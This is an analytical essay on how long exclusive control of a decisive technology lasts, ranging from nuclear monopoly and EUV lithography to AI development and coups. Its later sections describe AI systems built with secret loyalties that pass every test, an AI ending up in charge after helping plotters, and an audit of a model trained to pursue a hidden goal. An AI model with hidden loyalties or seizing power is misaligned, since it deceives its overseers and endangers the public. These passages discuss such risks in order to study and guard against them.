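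One crisis cannot settle the matter, so Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), examined 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to give something up or change their behaviour. Threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann think that nuclear weapons deter attacks but are poor tools for taking things, because they don't help a state seize territory intact, and the consequences of using them over a modest demand would be far too severe for the threat to be credible.

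Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and counted each side of each confrontation separately, which gave 52 observations. The side with the larger arsenal got what it wanted in about 54% of cases, compared with about 15% for the side with the smaller arsenal. He argues that the side with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks.

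The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether explicit threats work, including threats against states with no nuclear weapons. Kroenig asks who prevails in crises between nuclear powers, whether or not anyone made a demand. His data therefore include no case of sole control, and his 52 observations come in 26 pairs, so they represent far fewer than 52 independent events. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are closer to a monopolist's situation, but they have a selection problem. A state that fears the bomb may give way before anyone threatens it, and a nuclear power may make demands that are unusually hard to accept. The 20% success rate is still evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons make threats reliably effective, but it doesn't prove that they weaken threats.

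The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced the prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. That helps explain why a larger arsenal gives a country less leverage than its size suggests. It explains less about Truman, who could have fought an atomic war in 1948 without any risk to American cities and still made no demands backed by the bomb.

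### When others approached the bomb

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a bomb. By then the United States had thousands of weapons, and China could not strike American territory. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01). In July 1963 President Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials went on to study sabotage, raids by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, and air strikes.

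Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against all of these. He thought that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack would delay China by only a few years while doing the United States serious political harm. The government also could not be sure that it had found all the important sites. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, though they remained willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government again declined. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

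So the United States held back from attacking China's nuclear sites in 1964, although its shortage of bombs had ended long before. It also had less at stake than in 1949, since China would remain far weaker even with a bomb. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, but it did not do so either.

Other states have gone further. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Many of the attacks came during existing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway and the American bombing of Iraqi sites in 1991. The best-known exception is Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor.

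Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another country, or consider attacking it, when the two had already fought, when the other country was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests were very different. The last two conditions applied to the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, but it had recently been an American ally. By 1963 all three applied to China, which had fought the United States in the Korean War. The United States planned an attack on China in much more detail than it had on the Soviet Union, but did not carry it out. These conditions seem to predict whether a government will consider a strike better than they predict whether it will carry one out.

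## How long does exclusive control last, and what ends it?

The United States was the only nuclear power for just over four years, and it needed longer than that to build an arsenal that could have decided a war with the Soviet Union. A temporary lead becomes lasting dominance only if the holder can use it, before others catch up, to gain an advantage that will outlast it, such as a disarmed rival, a ban the holder can enforce, or an industry too large for latecomers to overtake. Whether a period of sole control is long enough therefore depends on how long it takes to gain such an advantage, and even a century is too short if the technology is useful only for defence.

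A lead can also become more valuable while it lasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines two AI projects six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level ability to the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower reaches the self-improvement stage only in month 15. The projects are still six months apart, but the gap in capability is now enormous, and the leader has three months to act before its rival begins to accelerate.

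### The gap between first and second

Bostrom compared six technologies that both superpowers regarded as strategically important during the Cold War.

| Technology | First holder | Second holder | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
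| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The average gap is about 26 months and the median is 20. Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical.

The figures depend on what counts as a working equivalent. The gap for the fusion bomb is longer than the years in the table imply, presumably because Bostrom measures it to the Soviet test of a true two-stage bomb in 1955 rather than to the weaker device of 1953. The gap in human spaceflight is one month only if the first American flight, which did not reach orbit, counts as equivalent to Yuri Gagarin's. The first American orbital flight came ten months after his.

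These six races also had an unusually strong runner-up. Both superpowers had money, scientists and a fear of falling behind, and the second to finish had usually started long before the first succeeded. A holder whose rivals have not started can expect more time. Most other countries took far longer than the second superpower. China, for example, first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union and the United States did.

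### From yearly risk to expected duration

If a holder has the same chance *h* of losing exclusivity every year, the probability that it still has sole control after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Exclusivity then lasts 1/*h* years on average, counting the year in which it ends.

| Yearly risk of loss | Average duration | Chance of lasting 2 years | Chance of lasting 4 years | Chance of lasting 10 years |
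|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 25% | 4 years | 56% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 2 years | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |

If exclusive control has a 25% chance of ending each year, it lasts four years on average, but it has only a 32% chance of lasting that long. A few very long spells pull the average up. A holder that plans on four years of sole control will therefore lose it early about two times in three.

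The holder may not know how long conversion will take either. If conversion is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance that it succeeds before exclusivity ends is the average length of exclusivity divided by the sum of that length and the average time for conversion. If exclusivity lasts four years on average and conversion takes two, the chance is 4/6, or two in three. Halving the average time for conversion raises this chance as much as doubling the average length of exclusivity.

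Assuming a constant risk that a rival will catch up is a simplification. A rival working through a known list of tasks poses little danger at first and a great deal near the end. If the rival is nearly certain to finish in about four years, a holder that needs three years to convert its lead will almost certainly have time. With a constant risk of 25% a year, the holder would have only a 42% chance of having enough time.

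Exclusive control also tends to end sooner when there are more rivals. If five independent programmes each have a 10% chance of success in any given year, the holder has a 41% chance of losing exclusive control each year and keeps it for less than two and a half years on average.

### How others get the technology

Exclusive control may also end because others invent the technology independently, which secrecy can't prevent. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics who didn't know of this work published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, long before the British disclosed theirs.

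A technology is easier to develop independently once people know it can be done. Engineers no longer have to persuade anyone that the goal is possible, and governments are more willing to pay. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. But Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that China has an advantage because commercial EUV now exists, so it is not starting from zero.

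The Chinese programme that Reuters describes also used more direct channels. Its team included recently retired ASML engineers, and one recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. The programme took components from older ASML machines and bought others on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts from lithography machines while cameras filmed each desk.

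Courts offer little protection against the loss of trade secrets. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to work in Beijing with government support.

A country can also buy a capability that it couldn't build. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticises research on imitation for giving little attention to the arms trade. A state that buys a fighter aircraft gets the military benefits at once, although it may depend on the seller for parts and training. The original holder is then no longer the only country that can use the technology, but it is still the only one that makes it.

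### Why copying is hard

Some knowledge exists only in people's skills and judgement. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, they think, nuclear weapons would become uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it from documents.

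The physicists who built the first bomb underestimated the engineering knowledge it would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work.

Britain's experience supports the argument. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947, about twice as long as the Manhattan Project. Britain also spent far less and had to build its own plutonium plants, which explains part of the delay.

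Tacit knowledge protects a holder best when few people have it and they have good reasons to stay. The former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote, in a passage reprinted by War on the Rocks, that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." But the people who have the knowledge can leave. According to Reuters' sources, China could hardly have reverse-engineered the EUV machines without the ASML veterans.

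New people can also learn to build the technology. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where states with new nuclear programmes found their workforce if they weren't hiring unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. They probably trained many of their own, which would have taken time.

A rival may know how to build a weapon and still be unable to adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) sets out *adoption-capacity theory*, which holds that an adopter needs the money to buy or build a technology and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training or operations to use it. If the technology is expensive but fits existing forces, rich rivals should follow quickly, while poorer ones look for an alternative such as an alliance. If it is cheap but requires a new kind of organisation, established powers may fall behind newcomers who have less to reorganise.

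The theory covers obstacles that a list of inventions would miss. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis writes that the things a country needs for a bomb include uranium or plutonium, physicists, and institutions capable of managing a very large construction project.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure, however. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to estimate how easily they could adopt suicide bombing, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF think size would be a better measure. Without an independent measure, it's too easy to attribute any slow adoption afterwards to a lack of capacity.

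Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitation has become harder. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that knowing the design of each does not guarantee that they will work together. They think this growth in complexity has offset the ways globalisation and better communications help technology spread. They compare Germany's success in matching British battleships before 1914 with China's long struggle to match American stealth fighters.

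The comparison between Imperial Germany and China supports the argument that complexity protects the leader, but complexity is not the only difference between the two cases. The Diplomat points out that export controls, intellectual property law and treaties against proliferation also slow the spread of modern weapons. Some of China's difficulty may therefore come from legal barriers that Imperial Germany did not face. Governments would have less need for those barriers if complexity alone protected the leader well enough.

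A rival can also counter the technology by building something different. It doesn't need its own stealth fighter if it can find the holder's aircraft by other means or destroy them on the ground.

### Four exclusive technologies

| Technology | Main protection | How sole control ended | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | A secret that few people knew | Byzantium probably lost the secret | Five centuries |
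| Arkwright's cotton-spinning machine | Patents and bans on exports and emigration | Foreign mills copied it | 15 years |
| HMS *Dreadnought* | Money and fast shipyards | Germany built an equivalent | Just under 3 years |
| EUV lithography | Complexity and export controls | It has not ended | At least since 2019 |

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy vessels from about 672. The chronicler Theophanes credited it to Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria, so Byzantium itself seems to have gained the weapon from an expert who fled there. Emperors guarded it closely, and in the tenth century Constantine VII told his son to refuse every foreigner who asked for it. The Bulgars captured 36 of the spraying devices and a supply of the liquid in 812, but there is no sign that they managed to use them.

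Greek fire helped Byzantium survive Arab attacks on Constantinople. It did not make the empire dominant, because it worked only at short range and in suitable weather, and it was of little use for holding provinces on land. When crusaders took the city in 1204, the defenders seem to have no longer had it. The Byzantines had let few people know the secret, which protected it from enemies but also made it easier to lose.

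Britain lost sole control of water-powered cotton spinning within about 15 years. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and in 1774 Parliament banned the export of cotton and linen machinery. Older laws already forbade skilled workers to emigrate. By about 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had opened a mill near Düsseldorf with copied machines. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, left for the United States in 1789 and reconstructed the machines there largely from memory. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

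Britain failed to keep its cotton machinery at home, yet it was still the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth in 1913. During its few years of sole control, and for decades afterwards, it had used its lead to build mills, train workers and find customers on a scale that its imitators took a very long time to match.

In December 1906, Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried many more of the heaviest guns. Germany's first equivalent entered service less than three years later, in October 1909. Germany already had shipyards, crews and a battle fleet, so it mainly needed money. Adoption-capacity theory predicts this pattern for an expensive weapon that requires little reorganisation.

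Gilli and Gilli describe Germany's dreadnoughts as a challenge to British superiority. The new design had also reduced the value of Britain's large lead in older battleships, but other navies were already planning similar ships, so Britain could not have preserved that lead by waiting. It kept building, and by August 1914 it had about three dreadnoughts for every two German ones. Britain had stopped being the only country with dreadnoughts almost five years earlier, so its advantage in 1914 came from the size of its shipbuilding industry.

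### Chokepoints and substitutes

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that it took nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. The machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focus the resulting light with mirrors that take months to make. Few companies can supply parts of this quality, and the German firm Carl Zeiss makes the optical systems.

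Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why such a company matters to governments. Networks of finance, communication and production often depend on a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others or to cut them off. Farrell and Newman call cutting others off the *chokepoint effect*.

The United States does not make EUV machines, but it has used ASML as a chokepoint by pressuring the Dutch government and controlling American technology. In 2019 the Netherlands blocked what would have been the first sale to China. The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would give the Netherlands, Japan and others 150 days to match American restrictions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). After that, the US government could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American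 technology.

Chinese chipmakers responded to the loss of EUV by spending more than $13 billion on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2024 and early 2026. Engineers can make quite advanced chips with these machines by exposing each wafer several times. The method costs more and wastes more chips, but it has allowed Huawei to produce its AI chips.

China is also starting to replace the DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has begun producing immersion DUV machines for delivery this year. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

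EUV is harder to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese team had completed a prototype early that year in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip, mainly because the team could not get optics as good as those from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

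In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a separate Chinese light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its output as 15 watts, about 6% of the 250 watts that ASML's sources reached in 2018–19. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts quoted in Jo's (2026) *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. They suspect the announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

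These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory may make a few working chips on a prototype years before a factory can rely on such a machine every day. If Chinese factories still lack a reliable machine in 2036, the western suppliers will have kept exclusive control for at least 17 years from the first commercial chips, far longer than any gap in Bostrom's table.

Export controls have probably both slowed China and strengthened its determination to end its dependence. Reuters' sources say the restrictions held back China's chip industry for years. China was already seeking self-sufficiency before 2019, but the controls gave its chipmakers a much stronger reason to buy inferior domestic tools, and toolmakers need customers to improve.

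### How quickly AI developers catch up

Measured gaps in AI are much shorter than those in lithography. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the lag of open models at about four months in 2026. Anyone can download an open model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap between closed models can be even shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the institute's simulated network attack only weeks after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

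A four-month lag gives the leading developer little time to exploit its lead by ordinary means, such as building factories or equipping an army. If a developer had a constant 25% risk of losing its lead each month, its sole control would last four months on average, with about a 3% chance of lasting a year.

The measurements don't show how long a decisive advantage would last. Developers can use models internally before releasing them, and two systems may pass the same test even though one is cheaper or more reliable. Many useful applications also need large numbers of chips, which downloading a model doesn't provide. The gap between two American companies doesn't show how long the United States could stay ahead of its rivals. Past lags, even steady ones, are a poor guide if progress suddenly accelerates, as in Bostrom's example of the two projects.

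The tacit knowledge Carter mentioned gives an AI company less protection against theft, because a model's weights are entirely written down. A thief who copied the weights would have an equivalent model as soon as he could run them, without learning how to train one. He would still lack the skills to build the next version, so the original developer could regain sole control of the most advanced system by building a better one.

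Bostrom suggests that an AI system running its own project might leak less than a human organisation, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire. Competitors could still invent the technology independently.

### What it costs to keep control

Closing one channel often helps less than a holder expects. Suppose independent invention, theft and trade each carry a 9% yearly risk of ending exclusivity and don't affect one another. The combined yearly risk is about 25%, and exclusivity lasts four years on average. Ending trade completely lowers the risk to about 17% and raises the average to nearly six years. But if losing trade makes rivals work harder on their own version, and this doubles the risk from independent invention, the combined risk returns to about 25% and the holder has given up its sales without prolonging its exclusivity.

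Those sales can be large. China accounted for 19% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, down from 36% in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. IO+ reports that the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. China may also retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials. The Dutch government objects that the United States is trying to decide another country's trade policy, so denial also strains the alliance this chokepoint depends on.

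Secrecy leaves the holder free to sell other things, but it makes the technology harder to improve and use. Outside experts can't find mistakes in a design they have never seen, and each additional user could leak it. British cryptographers kept their discovery secret, but others received the credit and built an industry on it.

Licensing keeps customers dependent and earns money for further research. The American government has allowed Nvidia to continue selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Licensing works best for products that need regular parts, software or repairs, because the holder can later withdraw that support. ASML's older machines in China need such servicing, which the MATCH Act would end. Critics warn that Chinese engineers might then take the machines apart and copy them. A holder that carries out a threat to cut off its customers also gives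 them less reason to remain dependent.

However, licensing can help the buyer become a competitor. John Moolenaar, one of the MATCH Act's sponsors, believes that China will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives the company out of the market. The risk is greatest when the buyer can learn to make the product by using it, and smallest when the product will be obsolete before the buyer can copy it.

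A holder can deliberately give up exclusive control by sharing the technology in return for help with the work or less fear among rivals. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but finds its later effects harder to judge. Sharing source code and scientific results could leave several developers so close together when advanced AI arrives that none of them feels able to slow down for safety. Sharing safety methods does not have this drawback, so a holder can choose to publish only some of its work.

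Sharing also requires the recipient's trust. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the United States would not even share its technology for milking cows. Sharing is easier among allies. Britain and Canada took part in the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress stopped the exchange of nuclear information with Britain, which then had to build much of its bomb programme itself.

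## Who inside the holding country or company ends up in control?

In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain and transferred control of the bomb from the army, which had built it, to civilians. Congress was dealing with a problem that a model omits if it treats the holder as a single decision-maker. A state or company is made up of people who disagree, and whoever controls the organisation also controls its technology.

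A decisive technology makes control of the country or company that holds it more valuable. People who dislike the boss at an ordinary company can leave for a competitor, but if their employer is the sole holder, no competitor has the technology. The winner of an internal struggle may also be able to use the technology against the losers, so even people with little desire for power may compete for control to keep it from a colleague they distrust.

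The economist Gordon Tullock (1980) modelled how much people spend on such a contest, assuming that each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Two equal contestants each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth to them. Five each spend 16%, or 80% of its value in total. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable, they spend ten times as much, although running the organisation takes no more work than before.

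Some people will also consider breaking the rules to take control. Like a rival deciding whether to resist the holder, a plotter has to weigh the gain from success against the loss from failure, each multiplied by its probability. At even odds, the gain only has to exceed the loss. With a 10% chance of success, it has to be more than nine times the loss. Few ordinary jobs are worth that much, but sole control of a decisive technology might be, so a holder has to worry about people with a poor chance of success as well as those at the top.

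### How coups succeed

Military coups are the best-documented internal struggles for control. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

Singh argues that during a coup, most officers care more about avoiding a civil war inside the army and not ending up on the losing side than about backing the side they prefer. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do, as the holder's rivals do when they choose between resisting and submitting. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that people on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. One common view instead treats a coup as a battle, which the side with more firepower wins, and another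 treats it as a kind of election among officers.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. They seize the radio station, announce that the government has already fallen and claim the support of the whole army, because if enough officers believe them, the army will go along with the coup.

Senior plotters find this easier. Top commanders can summon the others to a meeting and present the matter as settled. Middle-ranking officers command troops but usually need a public broadcast to reach the rest of the army, and the lowest ranks have to start with a mutiny. Singh's success rates, rounded here, also rise with rank. The last column shows how large the prize must be for a plot with those odds to be worth attempting.

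| Who leads the attempt | Approximate success rate | Smallest prize worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top commanders | Two thirds | 0.5 times the loss from failure |
| Middle-ranking officers | 40% | 1.5 times the loss |
| Lowest ranks | 30% | 2.3 times the loss |

These rates cover only plots that went ahead. Plotters who expected to fail mostly did not act, so a randomly chosen colonel would probably succeed less than 40% of the time. Top commanders also have more to lose, which partly offsets their better odds of success.

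In April 1961 a nuclear device was awaiting a test in the Algerian desert when four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. By some accounts one of the four, Maurice Challe, asked the officer in charge of the test to keep the bomb for them. De Gaulle's government had it detonated on 25 April. By then the coup was collapsing, largely because conscripts in Algeria had heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios forbidding soldiers to obey the generals. The plotters had almost no means of delivering the device to a target, but holding it might have made them look more likely to win.

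### Who could use the American bomb?

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the American bombs to a commission of five civilians. The armed forces would drop the bombs in a war but could not store them in peacetime unless the president ordered it. When Defense Secretary Forrestal asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Truman did not want to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel decide when would be the proper time to drop one".

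Civilian custody made an unauthorised attack harder, but it also slowed an authorised one, because the bombs and their crews belonged to different organisations. The delay became a more serious drawback as the Soviet Union built its own arsenal. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine bombs to the air force. President Eisenhower transferred many more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. President Lyndon Johnson gave them the rest in 1967.

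In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes a conflict between "always" and "never" in the control of nuclear weapons. The weapons should always work when the president orders their use and never when he doesn't, but most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve.

Coded locks eased the conflict because they let soldiers hold a weapon that they could not arm without the code. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 had found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little protection, in one case only a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

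People restrained by a lock have reasons to get around it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the air force set the launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denied this. The navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles, partly because it feared that a submerged crew might never receive the code.

All these measures protect the president's control from officers, but there are very few checks on the president, who can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, the cabinet or the military. Officers check that an order comes from the president, and no officer can carry it out alone, but none can legally veto a valid order. In August 1974, as President Nixon's position collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order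 from the White House. His authority to do this was doubtful, and the precaution depended on officers being willing to hesitate.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

AI might remove such hesitation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson starts with how people stage coups without AI, because his argument depends on what plotters need from others today.

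People trying to seize power need a great deal of cooperation. Suppose 20 commanders must all obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to 73%. Singh showed that real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. But a plotter whose forces are machines doesn't have to persuade soldiers that the coup will succeed.

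Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to power. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that pass every test, enter the armed forces and later act on the builder's behalf. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use the systems' skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them. Only the last route requires sole control of the technology, or something close to it. The other two would work even if several companies could make such systems, as long as one person commanded enough of them.

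The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) count a seizure of power as a coup only if it is carried out by elites within the state apparatus, whether civilian or military. A company director who used robots to take over a country would fall outside this fairly broad definition, so past coups provide little evidence about that route.

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 provide some evidence of how much an AI company's leaders depend on staff. The board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back. Each signature made it safer for the next person to sign. If AI systems had been doing the research, such a letter would have mattered much less, and control would have depended on who could give the systems orders. That might equally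 have favoured the board or Altman.

The proposed remedies are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. AI developers would write and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, let outsiders inspect systems for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to their best models. Governments would limit their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a major risk, and proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

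Buying from several suppliers may be less safe than it sounds. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of hiding a loyalty in its machines. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 10%. With three suppliers, each providing a third of the force, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third is compromised rises to 27%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised machines would resist the compromised ones. Many successful coups began with a small part of the army while the rest stood aside, so the rules for the uncompromised machines matter as much as the number of suppliers.

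Inspection has worked in at least one experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A company head who was hiding something would presumably give inspectors as little access as possible, and might have better AI than theirs to help hide it.

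Critics can also question whether the danger would arrive suddenly, because armies take years to buy equipment, and soldiers, legislators and judges would notice that a government was replacing them. Davidson and his co-authors expect competition with other countries to speed up military automation and weaken such objections. That is plausible, but a takeover using a robot army would still be slower and more visible than one by a few insiders with exclusive access.

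Another objection is that the AI might not obey the plotters either. Someone who relies on AI to overpower every human opponent has few humans left to restrain the AI, so an attempted human takeover could end with the AI in charge. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but it is no reassurance to anyone else, and a plotter who expects to lose power anyway may accept it.

### The argument from the One Ring

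Even a leader with no plan to seize power may change after gaining it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, compares a single project that outpaced the rest of the world to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which could dominate everyone and tempted everyone near it.

He suggests that power corrupts mainly by insulating its holder from social pressure. Most people have decent instincts, but they also live among others of similar power, whose help they need and whose anger they want to avoid. A holder who needs nobody can ignore other people's objections, including the correct ones. An organisation with this much power, or a good prospect of it, will also attract people who want power and will try to take over the organisation.

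These dangers call for different precautions. Careful selection might keep out an ambitious candidate, but it can't protect against a decent one who changes after five years in charge. To guard against that change, others must still be able to remove the leader, which is hard to guarantee once the leader commands a decisive technology.

Cotton-Barratt objects that if one organisation could overpower everyone else, everyone else would live at its mercy, even if it treated them well. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

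Several projects could check one another, though they might also collude. Alternatively, one project could train the best models and license them to many companies on equal terms. Cotton-Barratt is less comfortable with this arrangement, because someone would still control the licences.

He calls his case deliberately one-sided and grants that centralising may be the best option, or unavoidable. Competing projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards, and a single project might make some dangers easier to control. He would have more trust in a decision to centralise if the people making it openly acknowledged the problems with centralising.

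The argument about insulation has had no clean historical test. Truman had sole control of the atomic bomb, but he still needed Congress for money and voters to keep his job. Dictators with nuclear weapons have still needed guards and generals. The claim that complete independence would corrupt almost anyone is an extrapolation from people who had much less of it, so it seems a reasonable basis for caution but is hardly proof.

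### Anthropic and the US government in 2026

A company that holds a powerful technology also operates inside a state with laws and police. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI recounts in Persuasion that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could secure important software. For some weeks its managers decided who could use one of the most capable hacking tools, although a competitor soon had a model that could complete the same test attack.

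Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. A judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), but the legal fight went on.

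On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with added safeguards, mainly against use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Three days later the government changed course. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and including Anthropic employees. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

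Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required a licence for any foreign access and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. In it, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not explain what had made the restriction necessary.

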